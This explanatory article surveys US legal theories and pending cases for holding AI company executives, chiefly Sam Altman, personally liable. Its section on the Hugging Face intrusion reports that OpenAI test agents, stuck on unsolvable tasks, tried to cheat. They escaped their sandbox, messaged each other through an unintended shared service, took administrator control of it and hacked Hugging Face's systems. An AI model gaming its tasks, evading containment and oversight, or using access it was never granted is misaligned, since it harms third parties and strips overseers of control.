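# Legal action against the leaders of AI labs: theories, obstacles and precedents for personal accountability

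## How the law separates a company from the people who run it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People who believe that one of these systems harmed them usually sue the company. Some also want to hold its executives (the chief executive, president, founders and other officers who make its decisions) personally accountable. *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Edelson PC wrote for an anonymous woman suing in San Francisco, names as defendants four OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, whom the caption lists as "Samuel Altman, an individual".

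Lawyers disagree about whether claims of that kind should succeed. Some think existing law on injuries, consumers, investors, company management or crime already covers executives. Others want new statutes, and still others would hold only the company liable. The debate is mostly American because most of the companies and lawsuits are, and it starts from legal rules far older than AI.

### Limited liability and the ways around it

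A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes its own debts. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, which lets strangers pool money in a business that none of them manages. This rule protects people as owners, but it has never protected an owner, employee or chief executive from liability for wrongs they commit themselves.

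Suppose ten investors each put $50,000 into a trucking company, Alder Haulage. Its chief executive, Dana Reyes, owns no shares. A mechanic tells Reyes that a truck's brakes are failing, but Reyes orders it out anyway because a day's delay would lose Alder a contract. The truck hits a cyclist, who sues and wins $4 million against both Alder and Reyes. Alder has $1 million and no insurance, so it pays what it has and closes. The investors lose their $500,000 but owe nothing more, while the cyclist can pursue Reyes's house and savings for the remaining $3 million. Reyes owes that money for ordering the truck out, not for being chief executive. If the mechanic had told only the depot manager, who ignored the warning, Alder would still owe the cyclist, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but Reyes would very probably owe nothing.

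The personal participation rule applies to Reyes. It makes an officer liable for a wrong he or she directed, authorised or took part in, even when acting for the company. Courts differ on how close the involvement must be and how much the officer must have known.

Piercing the corporate veil means making a company's owners pay its debts because the company was a sham or because they abused it. Alder's investors would risk this if they had treated the company's money as their own and emptied its accounts when the cyclist sued. California courts ask whether the owner and company were really separate, and whether treating them as separate would produce an unjust result. Veil-piercing is poorly suited to cases against the leaders of AI companies. It doesn't reach an executive who holds no shares, and a business with billions of dollars of outside capital, thousands of staff and a working board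 does not look like a sham.

A legislature can also impose duties directly on individuals. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its financial reports, and made it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. Certification establishes in advance who is responsible for the report, whereas many other claims fail because responsibility can't be traced to an individual.

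Executives do not always personally pay the judgments against them. Companies commonly promise to pay their officers' legal costs, settlements and judgments, which is known as indemnification. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover some of what the law does not allow the company to pay.

### Private suits, enforcement actions and prosecutions

An executive can face three kinds of proceeding, and the same conduct can give rise to all of them.

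| Proceeding | Who brings it | How strong the proof must be | What an executive can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil suit | An injured person, a customer or a shareholder | More likely than not ("preponderance of the evidence") | Money: compensation and sometimes punitive damages |
| Government enforcement action | A state attorney general or a federal agency | Usually the same | Civil penalties, ill-gotten gains, freedom to carry on the conduct; in some fields, the right to serve as an officer |
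| Prosecution | A federal or state prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, a fine, a clean record |

The gap between the criminal and civil standards of proof matters in practice. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a civil jury held him liable for the same deaths in 1997. Some civil claims require a standard between the two. For example, a California plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence.

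Enforcement actions differ from private suits chiefly in that they don't require an injured plaintiff. The Florida Attorney General is suing under a state consumer statute that authorises enforcement in the public interest, so no individual victim has to come forward. The June 2026 suit names both Altman and OpenAI as defendants, and alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings. California's suit is narrower. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by Attorney General Rob Bonta on 16 November 2026, names only two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and no executive.

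Within weeks of the intrusion that led to California's suit, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking (*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). He compared the event to the Morris worm, a program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The defendant in that case was an individual, Robert Morris, the graduate student who had written and released the worm. A federal jury convicted him in 1990.

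### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claims. The defendant can answer it or file a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California state courts), a request to end the case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. If the case survives, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. If the case goes to trial, a jury or a judge alone decides it, and the loser can appeal. Appeal judges mostly review rulings of law and seldom disturb findings of fact. The process can take years, and many cases settle before it ends.

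Claims against individuals tend to fail at the motion to dismiss. Complaints often describe what "defendants" did without saying what the chief executive did personally, and a judge who finds only a job title will dismiss the claims against the executive while letting those against the company proceed. The leading federal decision on how much a complaint must contain is *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in which a man detained by federal agents after the attacks of 11 September 2001 sued the former attorney general and the director of the FBI, among others. The Supreme Court held that the complaint did not plausibly allege that the two officials themselves had a discriminatory purpose, and that they were not liable for their subordinates' acts merely because they supervised them. An executive who lives and works in another state can also argue that the court has no jurisdiction over him or her,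 an objection that may not be available to the company.

This timing is a problem for plaintiffs because the emails and minutes that would show who decided what are in the company's files. A plaintiff normally gets them only in discovery, and by then the judge may already have dismissed the claims against the executive. Plaintiffs can try to avoid this by suing the company first and adding people later. California's complaint against OpenAI lists "Does 1-100" after the two companies, as placeholders for parties the state may name as the case develops. But California lawyers routinely add Does, so their presence is weak evidence that Bonta has any executive in mind.

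Discovery may prove the most valuable part of such a case, even if no individual ever becomes a party to it. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

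The event behind California's suit is the best-documented loss of control over AI systems so far, and much of the argument about executives refers to it. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Both ran as agents, meaning that they used tools and worked through tasks by themselves. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, it ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

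Of the 898 tasks in the test set, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got around the sandbox's controls, exchanged messages through a shared software service that OpenAI had not meant for that purpose, and reached the public internet on 8 July. There they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material on their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories, using login credentials found online and previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

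California's complaint says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. It alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That number is better supported than most allegations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The three researchers, from the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. However, they depended on OpenAI for the records, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

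OpenAI was slow to learn of all this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its internal systems on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

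OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the agents' activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response, whom it does not name. Holding an executive liable for personal participation would require connecting that executive to one of these decisions, or to the decision to test with safeguards off.

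In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the plainer account released with the technical report, OpenAI conceded that the incident "should never have occurred", that early signals should have prompted a faster response, and that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. It did not admit that it knew the sandbox would fail, and it described the flaws that the agents exploited as previously unknown.

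The California Attorney General goes much further, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its testing, and stonewalled the state's investigation. The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control during testing, a figure OpenAI reportedly supplied. By the complaint's count, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, only 27 of these were public when Bonta sued. The figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri also denied any stonewalling and told Myrow that OpenAI had briefed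 Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

Since July OpenAI has changed how it trains and tests models. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had moved frontier training off the live internet and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. California disputes that these changes have worked. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox and reached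 an outside chatbot, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the escape.

### Harm done and harm feared

The intrusion has already harmed Hugging Face, which lost control of some of its systems and could in principle sue for its costs, as the cyclist sued Alder. The law for such cases deals with past events. The plaintiff proves an injury, shows who caused it and asks for money, and a prosecutor likewise starts from an act that someone has completed.

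Many people who want AI executives in court worry more about something that has not happened, such as an agent shutting down a power grid or a system that nobody can switch off. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and writes of the possibility of "real loss of control". Different law applies to harm that has not yet happened. A government can ask a judge to stop dangerous conduct before it injures anyone, as California does in its public nuisance claim over OpenAI's testing. A legislature can impose safety duties and penalise a breach whether or not harm follows, and a few crimes consist of creating a danger. A private person who fears a catastrophe but has so far lost nothing generally has no claim for damages, however large the danger, and may lack the injury or legal interest (standing) needed to bring any case in federal court.

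## The case that ordinary injury and consumer law already reaches executives

Lawyers for bereaved families and the attorneys general of Florida and Texas argue that existing law already reaches the leaders of AI companies. They start from personal participation, the rule that made Dana Reyes liable for sending out a truck with bad brakes. A chief executive who releases a product over the safety staff's objections has also made a decision that can injure people. Negligence law has no exception for software or for corporate officers. On this view, a chief executive may even be easier to reach than a depot manager, because a company's top leaders decide when to release a frontier model and how long to test it.

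Plaintiffs have shown the same confidence in existing law in suits that seem to target only the company. Nebraska was one of eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said the suit "simply holds OpenAI to the same standards under Nebraska law as any other company", according to Anews' *8 US states sue OpenAI, citing risks ChatGPT poses to children* (2026). Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

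Deterrence is a better reason than money for adding Sam Altman to a suit against OpenAI. The cyclist needed Reyes's house because Alder Haulage had run out of money, but plaintiffs who sue Altman are not worried that OpenAI can't pay. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, puts the company's value at more than $850 billion in his complaint of June 2026. A company can treat a judgment as a cost of doing business, but that is harder for a person who is named in it. A court order against a person can also follow that person to the next company.

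### What each claim requires

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. To hold an individual liable, the plaintiff must prove all of this about that person, and proving that the company was careless is not enough.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court considered when directors can be personally liable for injuries to others. A resident of a condominium complex with a crime problem had installed extra outside lights. The board ordered her to stop using them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court let her sue the directors individually. It distinguished the duty directors owe their organisation, where the law gives their business decisions considerable protection, from their ordinary duty not to injure other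 people. Directors can be liable if they authorised or took part in the harmful act, or if they knew, or should have known, of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to address it. But a director is not liable if a prudent person who knew only what the director knew would have done the same.

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings and that the defect caused the injury. Uthmeier pleads both of the usual tests for defective design, alleging that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its dangers outweigh its benefits. This theory is harder to use against an executive than against a company, because strict liability falls on whoever is in the business of making or selling the product, and ChatGPT's seller is OpenAI, the company Altman runs. The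 plaintiff must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. A federal judge in Florida sided with the plaintiff on that point at an early stage of a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

Fraudulent misrepresentation is better suited to claims against individuals, since a person who tells a lie is liable for it whether or not an employer benefits. The plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false, meant others to act on it, and injured someone who acted on it. Knowledge is the hardest element to prove, because an executive who sincerely believed an over-optimistic safety report has not committed fraud, however careless the belief.

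State consumer-protection statutes require the plaintiff to prove less. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. The state does not have to prove that any user believed the claim. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard that includes what most lawyers would call negligence.

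Penalties per violation add up quickly when a product has millions of users. In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations by Meta in a child-safety case, and at $5,000 each the penalty came to $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, the same count would bring a $750 million penalty. Uthmeier has talked of billions. The Florida statute applies to any person who commits a willful violation, so the court could order both Altman and OpenAI to pay without piercing the corporate veil.

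### The federal test for deception, and the Drizly order

Florida's statute follows section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Florida's legislature has told the state's courts to give "great weight" to federal interpretations of that section. This helps the attorneys general because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used section 5 against individuals for decades.

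A leading case is *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), about two men whose companies sold vacation vouchers by telephone. Once the FTC has proved that a company deceived consumers, it can get an injunction against an individual by showing that they either took a direct part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make the individual pay, the FTC must also prove that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected fraud and chose not to look.

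A job title proves almost nothing in an ordinary injury case, but it establishes most of what a plaintiff needs under the FTC test, because a chief executive who sets company policy nearly always has "authority to control" how the company describes its products. The remaining dispute is over what the executive knew. Florida's appeals courts have sometimes been stricter. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), one of them required a private plaintiff to allege that the individual participated directly in the improper dealings, and Uthmeier's lawyers have taken care to plead participation as well as control.

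The precedents are weaker because many involve small businesses whose whole trade was deception and whose owners directed the sales pitch. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order in a case closer to that of a technology company. In 2020 a hacker had taken the personal data of about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company that Uber later bought. The FTC alleged that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known of security problems for two years, and that Rellas had hired senior people for other jobs but nobody to run security. The order binds Rellas by name. If he becomes chief executive or majority owner of another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there too.

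A similar order in an AI case might require a chief executive to maintain a safety-testing programme wherever he or she worked. But the Drizly order was a settlement, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have won, and Rellas paid no penalty. Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented from naming him, arguing that the agency was substituting its own judgment about corporate priorities for the company's. The FTC's power to collect money has also shrunk since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court closed off the route the agency had most often used to win refunds in court. State attorneys general, who are the ones suing, can still seek penalties.

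### What Florida says Altman did

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, filed in Highlands County on 1 June 2026, has ten counts against five OpenAI entities and Altman, who is named in nine of the counts. Four counts allege violations of the consumer statute through unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception, and the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public).

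Some of what Uthmeier's complaint contains about Altman could describe any chief executive. He "personally directed" the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT. He chose which features went into production. He controlled, approved and ratified the unlawful conduct. A judge looking for evidence of a personal wrong would get little from these sentences alone. The specific allegations are more useful:

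- In December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them. At the same meeting he failed to mention a product release that had not completed a required safety review.
- In 2023 he told OpenAI's president that a new model needed no safety review, citing legal advice. The general counsel, asked about this, wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
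- He pledged a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might turn against people. The team got 1% to 2%.
- In spring 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to the day before a Google release, and a one-week evaluation replaced months of testing. Safety staff asked for more time, and Altman "personally overruled them".
- He promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

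These are allegations, and Uthmeier pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for facts they do not know at first hand. The first three episodes come mostly from a *New Yorker* article of April 2026. They also have a legal problem that better evidence would not fix. If Altman misled his board, or denied a research team the computers he had promised, he most directly wronged OpenAI's directors and the people to whom he made the promise. A Florida consumer would have to show how the lie to the board led to a worse chatbot. Only the GPT-4o launch and the GPT-5 slogan reached the public directly, and OpenAI can argue that the slogan is ordinary sales talk, too vague for anyone to rely on.

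The fraud count is the only count that leaves Altman out, which may be because it concerns OpenAI's claims about teenagers. One example is a company LinkedIn post saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", which Uthmeier does not attribute to Altman. The count also alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that the product was unsafe for teenagers, but showing that OpenAI should have known is not enough for fraud.

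### The GPT-4o launch as a negligence claim

The GPT-4o launch is the item on Florida's list most like Reyes and the truck. The best case for testing that comparison is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and gave him practical help. They plead negligence, product liability and wrongful death, and also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

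Suppose Adam's parents could prove everything Uthmeier alleges about the launch. They would first have to show that Altman owed their son a duty of care. *Frances T.* helps them because it makes leaders answerable to outsiders for physical dangers they personally create or control. OpenAI's lawyers could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the same court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The parents would reply that the pastors had only failed to prevent a death, while ChatGPT allegedly helped cause one.

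Altman breached his duty of care if a prudent chief executive who knew what he knew would have given the testers more time. Cutting months of testing to a week to beat a competitor looks bad, and a jury might need little persuading. But the answer depends heavily on what the staff told him. Uthmeier says they wanted to test how the system could be flawed or harm users. The people who later called the process "squeezed" belonged to OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. If the extra weeks would have gone into tests for weapons or hacking, Altman could have been careless about those dangers but not about the risk to a distressed teenager.

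The same mismatch affects the evidence of what Altman could foresee. Uthmeier quotes him at length on AI ending the world, including a 2015 remark that it will "probably most likely" do so. A negligence plaintiff has to show that the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm that happened, and fear of human extinction is poor evidence that someone foresaw a chatbot encouraging a suicide. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is better evidence because it warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. That is much closer to what plaintiffs complain of, though still not the same. But OpenAI had published the report, so it is hard to use as evidence of concealment.

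The parents would then have to show that the shortened testing caused their son's death eleven months after the launch, and a longer review might not have prevented it. Uthmeier's evidence for Florida includes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but this does not help the parents prove causation because it concerned an update released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Nobody disputes the last element, the injury itself.

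Unlike most claims against executives, this one identifies a decision, a date and the person who made it, which should help it survive a motion to dismiss. The supporting evidence is weaker. Uthmeier's only citation for the paragraph alleging that Altman overruled his staff is to a news article quoting an employee, who said, "They planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to ..." The quotation does not mention Altman. The Raines' lawyers made the same allegation about him in 2025, so Florida may be repeating their claim rather than independently supporting it. An email or a witness from inside OpenAI could settle the question, but the plaintiffs need discovery to obtain either.

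Florida's negligence count is harder to win than the Raines' would be. The state claims damages on behalf of "the State of Florida and its citizens", but in a negligence case the injured person normally sues. The most prominent local harm in the complaint is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Uthmeier alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, discussed the attack with ChatGPT. But Uthmeier's list of people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect" does not include Ikner, so the complaint never ties the launch decision to the shooting.

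### From state court to federal court and back

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count about children's data depended on a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and that this brought the whole case under federal jurisdiction. According to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026), the state replied that it was suing only under Florida law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports her finding that state consumer claims do not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they rest on a violation of federal law.

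The ruling did not decide Altman's liability, but it probably helps Uthmeier, who has asked for a jury and presumably wanted one in Highlands County. On 28 September he asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments had "an important role to play" in setting safety standards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In mid-November Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* still listed the case as under deliberation, and no ruling on the injunction or the claims against Altman had been reported by early December.

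Altman can also object that, as an out-of-state executive, he is not subject to the jurisdiction of a court in Florida. His lawyers preserved this objection by stating in a footnote to every federal filing that he "is not making a general appearance". According to Tom's Hardware, this sets up a motion to dismiss him individually. *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) supports the objection. In that case, the victim of a crime at a 7-Eleven store in Florida sued the chief executive of the chain's parent company, who worked in Texas, over poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that an executive who acts outside the state, and only on the company's behalf, cannot ordinarily be made to defend a suit in Florida.

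The court made an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, which may be one reason Uthmeier calls Altman's conduct "reckless and willful". But he weakened his position by leaving Altman out of the fraud count, and will have to argue that the deception count, or a deliberate decision to cut safety testing, falls within the exception. The jurisdiction dispute could easily end Florida's case against Altman before any court considers what he did. The Raines do not have this problem, because Altman lives in California.

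### Texas, and the states that left Altman out

Texas brought a narrower suit on 23 October 2026, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued six OpenAI entities and Altman in Collin County. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the suit relies on two state laws, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, which covers children's use of online services. Paxton wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas, and independent safety approval before OpenAI releases new models to Texans. Other cases are challenging the SCOPE Act itself.

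Paxton's theory of personal liability is simpler than Uthmeier's. His complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*, relies on Altman's "direct involvement" and on "the deceptive statements he has personally made regarding his firms' products". Texas law is unusually receptive to this theory. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held a homebuilder's salesman personally liable, under the deceptive-practices statute Paxton invokes, for what he had told buyers about their lots. The salesman was liable even though he was speaking for his employer and may have believed what he said.

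If *Miller* applies, Paxton does not have to show who cut the testing of GPT-4o, or why. He has to find statements by Altman that were false or misleading and specific enough to be actionable. His opening quotation, the 2015 remark about AI ending the world that Uthmeier also uses, does not qualify because it does not claim that the product is safe. Paxton can use it to argue that Altman knew of dangers when he later praised ChatGPT, though that argument is open to the earlier objection that extinction and bad advice to teenagers are different risks.

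The eight states that sued nine days before Texas were Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each sued in its own state court. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and designed it in ways that endangered children. Their claims vary with local law, and Nebraska, for example, also invokes a statute on age-appropriate design. Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

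Press accounts of these eight suits do not list Altman or any other executive as a defendant, even in West Virginia, where the attorney general sued eight separate OpenAI corporate entities. California also left individuals out in November. The reasons are probably practical. Naming Altman invites a fight over jurisdiction and requires evidence about his own decisions, while OpenAI can pay the penalties and change the product on its own. Prosecutors and regulators often sue only the company for such reasons. But the omission of executives weakens the claim that existing law plainly covers them, since most of the state lawyers who have examined OpenAI most closely have not relied on that claim.

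| Case | Court | Individuals named | Main claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) | San Francisco Superior Court | Altman | Negligence, product liability, Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death | OpenAI denies liability; no verdict reported |
| Florida (June 2026) | Highlands County circuit court | Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance; fraud against OpenAI only | Returned from federal court in September; no injunction ruling reported |
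| Eight states (October 2026) | Each state's own courts | None in press accounts | Consumer protection; public nuisance in some suits | No rulings reported |
| Texas (October 2026) | Collin County District Court | Altman | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, SCOPE Act | No rulings reported |

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's spokespeople have defended the product to reporters but have not addressed Altman's own conduct. After Florida sued, the company described ChatGPT as an all-purpose tool that very many people use lawfully each day, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes a spokesperson saying of the university shooting that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". OpenAI responded to Texas that it had worked with experts to improve its safeguards and wanted policies covering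 "the entire AI industry - not just one company". FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists some of those safeguards, including advice from more than 170 mental health experts and a tool that predicts a user's age. Better safeguards now may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they are not a defense to a claim about what OpenAI and Altman did in 2024.

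In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms of use that required parental consent for minors and prohibited using the service for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents can accept that figure and still argue that a system is defective if it urges help in one message and discourages it in another.

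OpenAI has gone further in the private suits over the university shooting, which are in federal court in Florida. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that it is not liable for someone's criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

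These defences would protect Altman as well, because an officer cannot be liable for taking part in a wrong that the law does not recognise. They suit the shooting better than the Raine case. No third party committed a crime against Adam, and he had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide, so OpenAI can't easily claim that its systems held no sign of danger. Altman is in a better position than his company on this point, because nobody alleges that he read Adam's conversations. Whatever he knew in 2024 was about the model in general, and his lawyers can argue that every chief executive in the industry knew as much.

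## The case for securities claims by investors

Investor suits are the most developed way of holding executives accountable for what they say about risk. Federal securities law requires named executives to sign a company's main disclosures, so investors' lawyers often already have evidence of an executive's personal involvement. Florida's lawyers, by contrast, have to prove which decisions about ChatGPT Sam Altman made himself. Shareholders file roughly two hundred securities class actions a year in the United States, and usually name the chief executive and the finance chief as well as the company. The large AI labs were hard to sue this way while they were private, but SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

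The wrong in a securities fraud case is misleading investors, so an executive who runs a dangerous lab but tells them the truth about it does not commit fraud.

### What Rule 10b-5 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942. The rule bans fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies. An investor who sues under it must prove five elements.

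The defendant must have made a false or misleading statement. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is the person with ultimate authority over it. A chief executive speaking to investors meets that test, but a researcher who drafted a passage on safety for the chief executive does not. Under *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an executive who knowingly passes on someone else's lie can also be liable.

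The statement must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material. General statements of optimism, such as "we take safety seriously", are usually immaterial.

Scienter, the third element, means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness about the truth. Most claims that fail early fail on this element. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires a complaint to state facts that raise a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The act also pauses discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, so investors must get their evidence from former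 employees, leaks and government investigations. An executive's public warnings about AI may help show what he or she knew.

The investor must also have relied on the statement. Few shareholders read filings, so *Basic* lets courts presume that anyone buying on an efficient market relied on a price that reflected the company's public statements. Without that presumption, each class member would have to prove reliance separately, which would make class actions nearly impossible. Buyers of private shares normally have to prove their own reliance.

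Finally, the deception must have caused a loss. The investor has to show that the price fell because the truth came out. Paying an inflated price is not enough, according to *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005).

Executives who made no statement themselves may still be liable as control persons. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who controls a violator shares its liability unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Some courts also require the plaintiff to prove that the controlling person culpably took part in the fraud. Elon Musk would struggle to deny control of SpaceX, where he holds 85.1% of the vote, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). Control is less clear at Anthropic, where the seven co-founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50,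 breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Any one of them could argue that they have no control individually.

### Silence, half-truths and opinions

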